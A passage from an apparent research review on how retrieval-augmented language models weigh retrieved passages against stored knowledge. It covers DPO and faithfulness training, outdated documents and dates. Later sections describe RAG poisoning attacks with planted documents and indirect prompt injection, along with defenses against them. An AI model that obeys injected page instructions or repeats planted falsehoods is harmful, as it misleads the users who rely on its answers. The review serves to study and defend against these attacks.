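Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the cause is how preference data treats harmful claims. Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of an article claiming that vaccines alter human DNA. A faithful summary may be rejected under a "harmless and helpful" standard because it repeats misinformation. DPO then makes faithful summaries of such articles less likely, and the model also becomes less faithful when summarizing other claims that contradict its stored knowledge. They argue that preference training penalizes repeating a harmful claim much more heavily than summarizing inaccurately.

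The DPO loss has no term for how serious an error is, so such an imbalance would have to come from the preference pairs, for instance if many of them penalize harmful content and few penalize inaccurate summaries.

To test the idea, they gave the reward model released with Tulu 3 a faithful and an unfaithful response to each opposing claim, in two formats. It preferred the faithful response in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety. They conclude that the training signal is weakest where models are least faithful, but the detailed results fit this poorly. The reward model preferred the faithful response least often (23.1% of pairs) on plain factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, and did so in 72% and 94% of pairs in the two categories on stereotypes. Yet the finished Tulu-3 8B faithfully summarized 67.3% of the documents with factual errors and only 50.0% of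 those with stereotypes.

Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not show whether DPO itself causes the gap. Training on the same preferences with another algorithm might produce the same gap, and testing this would require training matched models on identical data with different algorithms.

Other results suggest that the algorithm is not the cause. Context-DPO uses the same loss with labels that favor the passage, and it makes models follow passages more. *SFAD* (2026) reports a similar effect on 200 conflicts between a source and stored knowledge. A model fine-tuned on conflict data still relied heavily on its memory, while models trained with DPO on such data followed the source more. A new set of preference pairs worked better than ConFiQA's.

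### Removing the safety data

If training against harmful content causes the gap, removing that training should shrink it. Zahraei and colleagues tried this with the public Tulu 3 data, starting from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. They used a language model to find every training response that showed safety behavior, such as a refusal, a warning or a moral objection. They removed those responses and repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. The table gives the FaithGap after both fine-tuning and DPO.

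| Documents | All training data | Safety data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Facts and mathematics | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Contested questions | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| All | 21.8 | 20.2 |

The overall gap barely changed because a 7.5-point drop on safety documents was partly offset by a 4.2-point rise on facts and mathematics. The model's score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4, which shows that the filter removed most of what it was meant to.

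Zahraei and colleagues call safety training "a primary driver" of unfaithfulness on sensitive topics. The figures support a weaker claim, because about four-fifths of the gap on safety documents remained without safety training. The remaining gap may come from what the model learned in pretraining, or from ordinary preference pairs that reward correct answers. A model that has learned to prefer true statements might correct a false document whether or not the claim is dangerous.

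### Rebuilding the preference pairs

The second experiment changed what DPO rewards. Zahraei and colleagues started from the fine-tuned Tulu-3 8B and ran DPO on 1,119 new pairs, in which the preferred response faithfully summarizes an opposing document and the rejected one does not. The resulting model had a FaithGap of 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points of the model trained with ordinary DPO.

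The copy of the model from before DPO gives a useful comparison. All three rows use the same prompt, without a system message.

| Tulu-3 8B | Confirming documents (%) | Opposing documents (%) | FaithGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 94.7 | 88.4 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary DPO | 95.7 | 74.1 | 21.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on rebuilt pairs | 97.4 | 86.7 | 10.7 |

The model trained on the rebuilt pairs summarized opposing documents no more faithfully than the model that had no DPO. The experiment is good evidence that the ordinary pairs cause much of the loss of faithfulness, because the DPO runs differed only in their pairs. But it is weak evidence that faithful pairs restore any of it, since leaving out DPO would have reduced the gap further.

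Skipping DPO, however, would lose the other benefits developers use it for. Zahraei and colleagues did not test whether the retrained model was still capable and safe. A more useful experiment would train on both faithful and ordinary pairs and check whether the model keeps the benefits of each.

### Asking for faithfulness

The third remedy, a prompt instruction to report only what the document states and to be strictly faithful to it, often worked well. On opposing documents, GPT-4o's rate of faithful summaries rose from 78.6% to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3's from 83.2% to 97.0%. The median gain across 15 models was 8.8 points.

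Zahraei and colleagues report that the instruction made five of the 15 models worse, but their detailed results show four declines and no change for OLMo-3 7B after fine-tuning. Scores fell by 6.6 points for Gemma 3 12B, which stopped adding disclaimers, 5.2 for the finished Tulu-3 8B, 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.3 for the fourth model. Smaller models seem to be at risk, so an operator can't assume an instruction that helps GPT-4o will help a small open model.

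GPT-4o had this instruction in its prompt when it wrote the summary that reversed the radiation document's meaning. Such failures became rare but were still just as hard to spot.

Zahraei and colleagues also changed a model's internal activations, as Minder and colleagues did with their switch between sources. In Gemma 3 27B, they found a direction that separates phrases like "according to" from words like "despite" and "unfortunately". Pushing the model along a related direction raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93% on 100 test items. The benefit collapsed when they pushed about twice as hard as the best setting.

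### The judge's rules

A language model assigned all the labels, and *Task Matters* warns that a model's stored knowledge may bias its judgments. Zahraei and colleagues checked their judge against five people on 100 summaries. A majority of the annotators agreed with the judge's choice among the eight labels for 99 summaries, and with its verdict on whether the summary was faithful for all 100. This agreement is reassuring, though the sample is small.

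The judge's instructions are a bigger concern. They list "according to the document" among the phrases that weaken a claim, so the judge can mark a summary as unfaithful just for attributing a claim to its source.

This probably matters little for Tulu-3 70B. After DPO, the judge labeled 3.6% of its summaries of opposing documents as hedged and 23.9% as silently inverted. It could matter more for OLMo-3 7B, where hedging accounted for 5.4 of the 13.2 points of unfaithful summaries.

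### Other formats and real posts

Retrieval-augmented models mostly answer questions, so a result about summaries may not apply to them. Zahraei and colleagues also tested models on three other tasks using the same documents: answering a question about the study's conclusion, deciding whether the document supports a claim, and copying out the main conclusion. The table shows the FaithGap before and after DPO.

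| Model | Summary | Question | Support | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 → 26.1 | 26.3 → 23.2 | 28.2 → 31.4 | 1.2 → 12.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 → 31.2 | 13.0 → 35.1 | 34.1 → 37.5 | 1.0 → 2.5 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 → 11.3 | 3.6 → 6.9 | 1.4 → 5.8 | 6.7 → 3.8 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 → 24.7 | 3.8 → 14.8 | 3.7 → 22.8 | 6.3 → 5.7 |

The gap rose in 13 of the 16 cases, but often by much less than for summaries. On questions, Tulu-3 8B already had a large gap after fine-tuning, and DPO slightly reduced it. When Tulu-3 8B reasoned before summarizing, its gap rose only from 19.1 to 21.6 during DPO, and the share of opposing documents it summarized faithfully rose from 67.3% to 73.9%.

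The documents are also unusual because Zahraei and colleagues wrote them to look as credible as possible, so that a model could not dismiss them for poor quality. When they gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, silent inversion almost disappeared, occurring in two of 4,592 responses. With the plain prompt, the judge still marked 37–46% of the summaries as unfaithful, mostly for hedging. Some of this hedging may be reasonable attribution, since a person summarizing a stranger's post would naturally write that the author "claims" something. Because the posts have no confirming versions, we also can't tell how much of the hedging depends on the models' beliefs.

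### Evidence from other experiments

Bi and colleagues showed in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that faithfulness can also fall without any training. They tested TruthX and other methods that leave the weights unchanged, and each made Llama 2 worse at accepting edited facts on MQuAKE. With ten worked examples that included reasoning, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 82.5% to between 60.5% and 65.7% with three of the methods, and to 26.5% with TruthX.

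In one question, the edited facts were that Stan Lee created the wrestling show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German. An altered model used the first edit and followed the chain to the US, but then wrote that the language was "not German". The methods raised the probability of stored answers and lowered that of the supplied ones. One of them, DoLa, made the model less faithful and also lowered its TruthfulQA score from 37.6% to 32.9%. Greater reliance on stored knowledge can therefore reduce faithfulness without any preference pairs, and without making the model more truthful.

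Fine-tuning could also weaken the use of context because its examples rarely require it. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few of the examples in three common datasets depended on text supplied earlier in the conversation. Marking those examples with a special indicator during fine-tuning improved the models' results on tasks that require reading a supplied text. The lack of such examples would help explain why some of the gap exists before DPO.

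The closest independent check on FaithConflict's main claim is *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which compares pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions in three families. When a false fact was swapped into a short context, the tuned models followed the context much less than the pretrained ones. When a coherent passage supported the false fact, the difference almost disappeared, and both versions followed the passage 88–100% of the time. The comparison covers all the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat model, so it cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

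FaithConflict's documents are coherent too, yet tuned models often misreported them. Subject matter may explain much of the difference, since FaithConflict's largest gaps were on stereotypes and misinformation. *Rewired or Gated?* also describes falling back on stored knowledge as the right response to a short, unsupported falsehood, whereas Zahraei and colleagues count it as a failure because they asked their models to report what a document states. Training that makes a model better at answering questions could therefore make it worse at summarizing, unless the preference data rewards correct answers to questions and faithful reporting in summaries.

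## Does training to follow passages make models easier to mislead?

Methods such as Context-DPO and CANOE reward a model for giving the passage's answer. Whether this makes the model more accurate depends on how often the passages are right.

Take only the conflicts between passages and stored knowledge. Let the passage be right in a share $p$ of them and stored knowledge in a share $q$. In the remaining cases, both are wrong. If a model follows the passage at rate $f$ and otherwise answers from memory, its expected accuracy is

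$$fp + (1-f)q.$$

| Conflicts | $p$ | $q$ | Accuracy at $f = 0.4$ | Accuracy at $f = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage usually right | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Memory usually right | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Raising $f$ by 0.1 changes accuracy by $0.1 \times (p - q)$, so following passages more often helps exactly when the passages are right more often than memory. The first row probably describes a company searching its own up-to-date manuals, and the second may describe a recent model searching a neglected archive.

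The formula assumes that a model follows right and wrong passages equally often. Wu and colleagues found otherwise, since Claude Opus accepted 90% of correct documents but only 31% of wrong ones. With two separate rates, accuracy becomes

$$f_{\text{right}}\,p + (1 - f_{\text{wrong}})\,q.$$

Training makes a model easier to mislead if it raises $f_{\text{wrong}}$. It can still be worthwhile if $f_{\text{right}}$ rises enough to compensate.

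### Faithfulness-trained models on false passages

Few experiments measure both rates for a model trained to follow its passages. The main comparisons for Knowledgeable-R1, TRACE, SPARK and TCR all include wrong passages, but none includes Context-DPO. *Seeing through the Conflict* has the nearest equivalent, a test of KAFT, which trains a model to follow any relevant passage, true or false. KAFT scored 3.5 to 4.5 points higher than plain prompting on misleading passages, but the paper's labels and figures contradict each other, so it is unclear whether a higher score means the model was more or less resistant to them.

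Context-DPO's results are more informative. Bi and colleagues used only false passages in these tests, so the percentage of responses that give the original answer is also the model's accuracy. The table gives this percentage before and after training.

| Model | ConFiQA: QA | ConFiQA: MR | ConFiQA: MC | Natural Questions, swapped answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.6 → 3.3 | 26.8 → 11.3 | 24.7 → 12.3 | 40.9 → 1.4 |
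| Llama 3 8B | 44.3 → 12.7 | 44.1 → 21.3 | 33.4 → 18.6 | 69.5 → 8.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.5 → 11.0 | 37.9 → 20.3 | 29.8 → 18.3 | 56.8 → 11.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 43.3 → 11.6 | 48.7 → 20.9 | 43.7 → 21.3 | 56.3 → 13.2 |

On single-fact questions, the four models gave the true answer 38.4% of the time on average before Context-DPO training and 9.7% after. This is strong evidence that the training makes models easier to mislead with this kind of passage.

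The other rate, $f_{\text{right}}$, may have risen much less. After Si and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with Context-DPO, it gave the passage's false answer on 14.7 points more of the ConFiQA questions. On the same dataset with true facts, its score rose by only 0.2 points. In the ParamMute experiments, which used real passages that corrected a wrong memory, a version of Context-DPO gained 2.2 points. Dividing 14.7 by 2.2 suggests that the training improves accuracy only if passages are right about seven times as often as memory when the two disagree. That ratio is very rough, because the two figures come from different questions and training runs. In both cases, researchers with a competing method did the training.

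CANOE did better in the comparison by Si and colleagues. It raised the model's use of false facts by 22.7 points and of true facts by 25.6, so it helps under nearly the same condition as the simple formula, when $p$ exceeds $q$. It makes the model repeat more false claims, but it also teaches the model to read accurately.

Knowledgeable-R1 shows that a model can do well on both kinds of conflict. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* reports accuracy for each kind separately. The figures below are for Qwen2.5 7B and match the published results for ConFiQA's MC task, although the paper's heading labels them MR. The untrained model's figure for right passages is calculated from its other published scores. The last two columns give the formula's results for the two mixes of conflicts above.

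| Method | Passage right, memory wrong | Passage wrong, memory right | Expected, $p=0.7$, $q=0.2$ | Expected, $p=0.3$, $q=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with passages | 59.7 | 19.8 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| GRPO | 72.2 | 46.5 | 59.8 | 49.6 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 69.1 | 79.6 | 64.3 | 68.5 |

The GRPO model does slightly better when the passage is right and much worse when the passage is wrong. It would do better overall only if passages were right more than ten times as often as memory. Both trained models are probably easier to mislead with false passages that differ from ConFiQA's edited ones.

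Repeating a passage's false answer can count as success in one paper and failure in another. Li and colleagues also tested SPARK on ConFiQA, but they followed Bi and colleagues in counting the passage's false answer as correct. On single-fact questions, Qwen3 8B gave that answer 27.2% of the time before training, 28.6% with SPARK and 19.4% with their version of Knowledgeable-R1. They present SPARK as the better method, although by the standard of the Knowledgeable-R1 paper, the lowest score would be best. SPARK taught the model to ignore passages that lack the answer, but this did not make it less likely to repeat a false answer from a passage.

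DPO does not have to make a model credulous. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) used it in a method called CR-DPO, which trains a model to compare a passage with its own knowledge. The researchers tested several styles of wrong passage, including a single sentence, an edited version of the correct text, an encyclopedia-style article and a text that repeated the wrong answer. The CR-DPO model's performance varied less across these styles than the other models' did.

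### The same trade-off without training

An instruction to follow the passage can have a similar effect. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from its context and given three true but off-topic passages. It declined to answer in all 147 runs. Without passages, and with a different instruction, it answered 83.7% correctly. Its stored knowledge included, for example, that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it replied "Not enough information" when the passages were off-topic. The researchers conclude that a false passage in such a system does not compete with the model's knowledge, because the model has already been told not to use that knowledge.

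When a model is told to stay faithful to its context, a factually wrong answer can be the correct response. *MisleadQA* (2026) reran 959 questions on six models with a prompt that told them to do this. A model following that prompt should give the false answer if it sees only a false passage, and decline to answer if it sees both a false and a correct one. The researchers caution that the prompt changes three things at once: how the model uses the context, how much it draws on outside knowledge and how often it declines.

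An operator can also adjust the balance while the model writes. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, calculate each next token's probability in three ways: from the original prompt, from a prompt to follow a relevant snippet, and from memory alone. They then combine them:

$$p_{\text{final}} \propto p_{\text{user}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{context}}}{p_{\text{memory}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

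A positive $\lambda$ favors the passage and a negative one favors memory. The method sets $\lambda$ partly from the user's request, starting with a weight of 0.9 on the passage if the user wants an answer strictly from the text, and 0.3 if the user wants the truth and warns that the text may mislead. With the 0.3 setting, accuracy on conflicts rose by up to 65.4 percentage points over ordinary retrieval. The largest gains came from tests where the passages contradicted the true answer, which means $p = 0$ in the formula and favoring memory can only help. Jin and colleagues also tested passages that support the right answer, but those sets do not separate out the cases where the model's memory is outdated.

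### Misinformation that reads well

The harm from faithfulness training depends on how many false passages the model would have rejected without it. Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost always gave up their answers when shown only false passages written by ChatGPT. So $f_{\text{wrong}}$ was already close to its maximum for fluent machine-written misinformation with nothing to contradict it, and training could hardly raise it further.

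Training to follow passages adds more risk with clumsy or implausible falsehoods than with convincing ones, because models often rejected the clumsy or implausible ones in tests by Wu and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues. Context-DPO trains models to stop rejecting them. For example, Llama 3 8B stopped correcting the false author of *The Silmarillion* after this training. A hoaxer might then succeed with a poor article where a convincing one was needed before.

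Sources that disagree should reduce the risk of a model being misled, but none of ConFiQA's pairs train it to handle a second passage that contradicts the first.

### Outdated documents

An outdated document was often true when it was written. For example, a late-2025 profile that names José Jerí as president of Peru may come from a reputable publisher and have been correct when published. Checks for suspicious wording or an unreliable source would not flag it.

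Lewis and colleagues' experiment with mismatched Wikipedia indexes showed that an old index can badly hurt accuracy. But their model's weights may not have held the newer names, so the result does not show how often a model follows an old passage over newer knowledge in its weights.

For facts that change, whether the document is newer than the model's training data probably matters more than how often the model trusts passages in general. If the document is newer, a conflict usually means that the fact has changed since training, so $p$ is high. If it is older, the model may have learned of a change that happened after the document was written, so $q$ is high. A faithfulness-trained model asked about Peru in late summer 2026 benefits from following a newer document, but with an older one it repeats the outdated answer "Jerí".

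Some methods assume in advance which source is more reliable. The Knowledgeable-R1 researchers give passage-based answers an extra advantage. They argue that context is updated frequently and is more reliable, as when a country has changed its capital. The argument suits a live news search, but it favors the wrong source when the passages come from an archive that nobody maintains. A system that leans toward memory makes the opposite mistake. Jin and colleagues' truth-seeking mode can replace the passage's answer with a stored one if the stored answer is consistent and much more probable from memory, and the original prompt does not favor the passage's answer. An outdated answer such as "Boluarte" could also meet those conditions.

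### Planted documents

A poisoned document differs from ordinary misinformation because an attacker chooses which question it will affect. PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues (2025), was the first systematic attack of this kind on retrieval-augmented language models. According to *TRIS* (2026), which presents a filter against such attacks, adding five texts per question to the collection produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time, without any change to the model.

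That figure depends on favorable conditions. *ADMIT* (2025), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, lists three assumptions behind earlier results:

- Planted texts make up most of what the search returns.
- The model can give a wrong answer without having to justify it.
- The system has no access to reliable sources.

If a system reads only five passages, five planted texts can fill its entire context. *ADMIT* reports that attacks with several planted passages are easy to counter when the search also finds the correct evidence. According to *Confundo* (2026), existing attacks work only if the system does not process documents before indexing them, which may be the case for short documents. The paper still treats the threat as serious and warns that operators who test their systems with weak attacks may gain false confidence. It presents an attack intended to work under more realistic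 conditions.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested ten models and found all of them substantially vulnerable despite their extensive alignment training, though Claude was markedly more resistant than the others. Retrieving more passages brought in more planted texts but didn't make the attacks more effective, because it brought in correct passages too. *Architecture Matters* (2026), which apparently summarizes the same benchmark, reports that it covered 13 attacks and 7 defenses and that planted texts also worked on more advanced retrieval systems.

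Testing whether faithfulness training makes poisoning easier would require running the same planted texts on one model before and after training, which Bi and colleagues did not do. *RAG Safety* (2025) provides related evidence from attacks on systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts like Wikidata. Giving a model knowledge of such graphs improved its performance on graph tasks but also tended to make it more vulnerable when an attacker had altered the graph. This fits the idea that a model better at using a source is also easier to deceive through it, although the training differs from Context-DPO.

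Average accuracy is a poor measure of this threat. Suppose a system handles 10,000 conflicts in a month and an attacker targets 20 of them (invented figures). If all 20 answers change from right to wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. A developer comparing models by the expected-accuracy formula would hardly notice, but the 20 people given false answers about a medicine or an investment could suffer serious harm. For the targeted questions, $p$ is 0, whatever its value across the whole collection.

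### False statements and injected commands

A retrieved page can contain false statements, such as that Jerí is still president, but it can also contain instructions to the model, such as to ignore the question and recommend a travel agency. Researchers call the second case indirect prompt injection. A model can be faithful to the page without obeying it. For example, when asked for a summary, it can report that the page contains an instruction to recommend the agency.

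Training on facts does not clearly teach a model to distinguish a user's instructions from text in a retrieved page. ConFiQA's passages contain descriptions, so a model learns from them neither to obey commands nor to refuse them. Bi and colleagues took the higher MQuAKE scores after Context-DPO as a sign that the models had become more faithful to user instructions. The edited facts in that test came from the user. If the same edit appeared in a retrieved page, the model might accept it just as readily, because nothing in its training indicates who wrote the text.

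*TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) tested whether the apparent source of an attack matters. It gave a model the same malicious text as a follow-up message, a retrieved document, a tool's output or a message from another AI agent. An attack counted as successful if the model had solved a problem correctly beforehand and got it wrong afterward. Resistance learned in conversation carried over poorly to retrieval. Across six versions of a model trained to resist attacks in follow-up messages, 18% of attacks succeeded in those messages and 53% succeeded when the same text appeared as a retrieved document.

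They then trained Qwen2.5 3B with GRPO on attacks presented as retrieved documents. The reward favored keeping a correct answer when the new evidence was invalid and correcting a wrong one when it was valid. They made 15% of the training material harmless so that the model could not succeed by rejecting everything. Attack success on retrieved documents fell from 65.5% to 6.1%, while accuracy without attacks stayed at 78–82%.

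This is encouraging, but the experiment does not fully separate commands from false content. Only one of the three types of attack gave explicit orders. Another presented a supposedly verified final answer, and the third offered a replacement chain of reasoning. The problems were also grade-school mathematics, so a model could check an answer by working through the problem again. It can't check the name of a president that way, so resistance to false facts may be harder to teach than resistance to commands. A model can ignore commands without knowing the truth if it follows a rule like the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which gives retrieved text no authority by default.

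### Leaving the problem to the retriever

Supporters of faithfulness training can answer that the search system should keep bad documents out through filters, source checks and comparison between documents, while the generator should accurately report what it receives. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) takes a similar position on poisoning. It argues that defenses require filtering instead of retraining, and that they need to work at the retrieval level because the attacker changes neither the retriever's weights nor the generator's. That reason alone does not show that defenses must work at the retrieval level, since changing the generator can still reduce the harm, as Knowledgeable-R1's results suggest.

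The reply is still a good one if the filter works well. In an example with invented figures, 100 conflicts follow the unfavorable mix above, with the passage right in 30, memory right in 60 and neither right in 10. The filter mistakenly removes 5% of the right passages, and the model answers from memory whenever its passage is removed.

| Share of wrong passages removed | Correct answers at $f = 0.4$ | Correct answers at $f = 0.8$ |
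|---|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 48.0 | 36.0 |
| 20% | 52.2 | 44.4 |
| 80% | 66.6 | 73.2 |

With the stronger filter, the more faithful model does better because most of the passages that reach it are now right. In this example, it overtakes the less faithful model when the filter removes a little over half of the wrong passages. But the calculation assumes that the model can answer from memory. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* would decline to answer whenever the filter left it with nothing useful, which avoids false answers but loses many correct ones.

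It is harder to have the retriever compare sources. RobustRAG, a method for withstanding corrupted search results, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that a few bad passages cannot influence how it reads the others. This works while good passages outnumber bad ones. If half of ten results are inconclusive, roughly the share in Hagström and colleagues' data, three planted texts can outvote two accurate reports. Old pages can also outnumber a recent correction, even if nobody planted them.

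Astute RAG addresses a different weakness by also asking the model for its own knowledge and combining it with the passages according to their source. On Natural Questions with Google's top result, it scored 51.2% with Llama 3 8B, against 54.8% for TCR and 47.8% for InstructRAG. It did not help with ConFiQA's false passages. On single-fact questions, Qwen2.5 7B gave the true answer 10.3% of the time with Astute RAG and 11.3% with ordinary retrieval, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 24.9% with ordinary retrieval to 17.3% with Astute RAG. Huang and colleagues report the same ConFiQA figures in their TRACE comparison, so that comparison is not a second test. The figures may also understate Astute RAG's performance. It scored only 1.7% on HotpotQA with Llama, against 24.4% for ordinary retrieval, which suggests a fault in how the researchers ran it.

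Both methods still rely on the language model to do part of the checking. *RAG Safety* reached a similar conclusion about knowledge graphs. The main weakness was in retrieval, but how well the whole system held up often depended on how well the language model resisted bad content.

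## Can a model tell which source is right?

Rewarding the correct answer teaches a model to choose between a retrieved passage and its stored knowledge only if something in the input or the model's weights distinguishes true passages from false ones. For facts that changed after training ended, there may be no such clue.

### When an update looks like an error

Suppose a model's training data ends in mid-2025, and in late summer 2026 someone asks it to name the presidents of two countries. For Peru, it receives a report that Keiko Fujimori has taken office. For the other country, whose president has not changed, it receives an article that a hoaxer has edited to announce a new president. The articles could be identical apart from the names. Both contradict the model's stored answers, and its weights contain nothing about either event.

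The model should accept the Peruvian report and reject the other article. Training on real updates rewards the model for accepting such claims, while training on passages with swapped names, where the true answer is preferred, rewards it for rejecting them. Developers who mix the two give opposite labels to prompts the model may be unable to tell apart.

Mixed labels can still teach the base rate, which is how often passages are right. Suppose the passage's answer is preferred in a share $p$ of the pairs and no clue shows which ones. Let $\delta$ be how much the log-probability of the passage's answer has risen relative to the stored answer since DPO began. The average loss is

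$$-p\log\sigma(\beta\delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\delta),$$

which is smallest when $\delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $p = 0.7$, $\delta$ is 1.69, so the model leans further toward the passage on every question, including those where the passage is wrong. With $p = 0.5$, $\delta$ is 0 and training changes nothing. If the model instead earns a point for each correct answer, its best strategy is always to use whichever source is right more often.

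Training on mixed labels can also lead a model to learn surface marks of editing, such as the leftover names in some ConFiQA passages. A model that relies on these marks may fail on a hoax that a person wrote from scratch.

Recent models have trouble telling real news from invented news. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, collected news published after four models' training ended and added articles about invented events. They showed each model one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated.

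| Model | Invented articles flagged (%) | Genuine passages flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 68.1 |
| All four | 97.9 | 45.7 |

If one article in 100 were invented, only about 2% of the articles flagged at the average rates would be invented. But when told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified it in 94% of cases. The invented articles therefore differ from real news in ways that models can detect by comparison, perhaps because a model wrote each one to fit a particular question. However, the models can't judge how readily to flag an article, and no search system can provide the number of false results it returns.

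### Confidence in the stored answer

A model has more reason to reject a contradicting passage when it is confident in its own answer. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* tests whether this works as a rule. It defines situated faithfulness as giving the correct answer whether or not the passage is correct, and scores it by asking each question once with a correct passage and once with a wrong one:

$$\text{SF} = \frac{\text{accuracy with correct passages} + \text{accuracy with wrong passages}}{2}$$

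A model that always follows the passage scores about 50%. A wrong passage cannot help, so a model that answers 60% of questions correctly from memory can score at most 80%. The table gives averages over six question sets, in percent.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage placed in the prompt, as in ordinary RAG | 53.9 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| Memory only | 70.8 | 59.0 | 47.4 |
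| Use the passage if confident in the passage's answer | 62.1 | 53.2 | 50.0 |
| Use memory if confident in the stored answer | 74.3 | 66.9 | 58.7 |
| Prompt the model to weigh both sources (better of two versions) | 78.1 | 69.5 | 55.7 |
| CR-DPO | – | – | 62.4 |
| Highest possible score | 85.4 | 79.5 | 73.7 |

Confidence in the stored answer was a better guide than confidence in the passage's answer. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) similarly found that a model's confidence does not properly reflect how unreliable its evidence is. But even an accurate confidence score can be useless for choosing between answers. If a model is right half the time and reports 50% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

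CR-DPO trains the model to reason about whether to trust the passage or its stored answer. When Llama's stored answer is wrong, the researchers show it a correct passage and ask it to explain why the passage is right. That explanation is the preferred response. To get the rejected response, they tell Llama, falsely, that its stored answer is right and ask it to explain why. When the stored answer is right and the passage is wrong, the explanation supporting the stored answer is preferred instead.

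Averaged over the six sets, CR-DPO raised accuracy with wrong passages from 10.2% to 42.3% and lowered accuracy with correct ones from 91.8% to 82.5%. On these figures, the training raises a system's overall accuracy only if more than about 23% of its passages are wrong.

The trade-off was worse on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. Accuracy with wrong passages rose from 2.7% to 29.3%, but accuracy with correct passages fell from 91.3% to 70.0%. This would be expected if the model relies on confidence, since it can be as confident in an outdated answer as in a current one. A model could learn that officeholders change and rely less on its memory of them, but it would then be more easily misled by a false report of a change.

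### Plausibility

Some false claims are easy to reject because they conflict with general knowledge. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers asked a model to judge 800 false claims about eight events that happened after its training and to name the basis for each verdict. The model reported having no reliable basis for 17% of the claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, compared with 55–63% for four other events, including the Paris Olympics. General knowledge is enough to reject some of the Forum claims, such as the claim that it implants microchips. These are the model's own reports, so they may not reflect how it reached its verdicts.

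Plausibility is therefore most useful against absurd claims, which models already tended to reject in the tests by Wu and colleagues. It can also lead a model to pick the wrong source. A model trained until mid-2025 would probably find a false report that Boluarte was still Peru's president in November 2025 more plausible than the true report that Jerí had replaced her.

### Dates

A passage written after training ended can report a change that the model could not have learned about. Using the passage's date as a clue requires knowing when training ended, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that stated cutoff dates are unreliable. A model may have learned of events a few months past its stated cutoff, so only its release date gives a firm upper limit on when training ended.

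Models respond to dates, but not always to the relevant one. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and asked about a date when the newer one was current. In one example, the older version lists the hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one lists him with the Boston Bruins. Each version showed when its text was last revised, which is enough to determine the right answer. It also showed a collection date, when a system had fetched that version, which doesn't indicate how current the text is.

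One version of each page had the question's own date as its collection date, and the other had the following day. Moving the question's date from the newer version to the older one cut accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open models. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. In a repeat on 128 other pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points when the models were told not to choose by collection date. Two stronger commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed only small effects. Reasoning before answering reduced Qwen3.5's loss from 30.1 points to 11.1.

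Models can also favor recent text too much. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them. All seven ranked passages higher when they had newer dates, and the dates reversed up to 25% of choices between equally relevant passages. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that models making forecasts gave recent news too much weight and often relied on unverified rumors. A model that always trusted the newest page would reject an outdated profile, but it would also accept a newly published hoax.

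### The publisher and the quality of the writing

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested whether models respond to the signs of quality that people look for. They collected real web pages on both sides of disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models one passage from each side and counted how often the models' answers agreed with each passage. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or made a passage less convincing. Adding a line stating that the text was about the question made models agree with the passage substantially more often, although anyone can add such a line to a false page. The researchers left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so the results don't show whether models would have used the publisher's identity.

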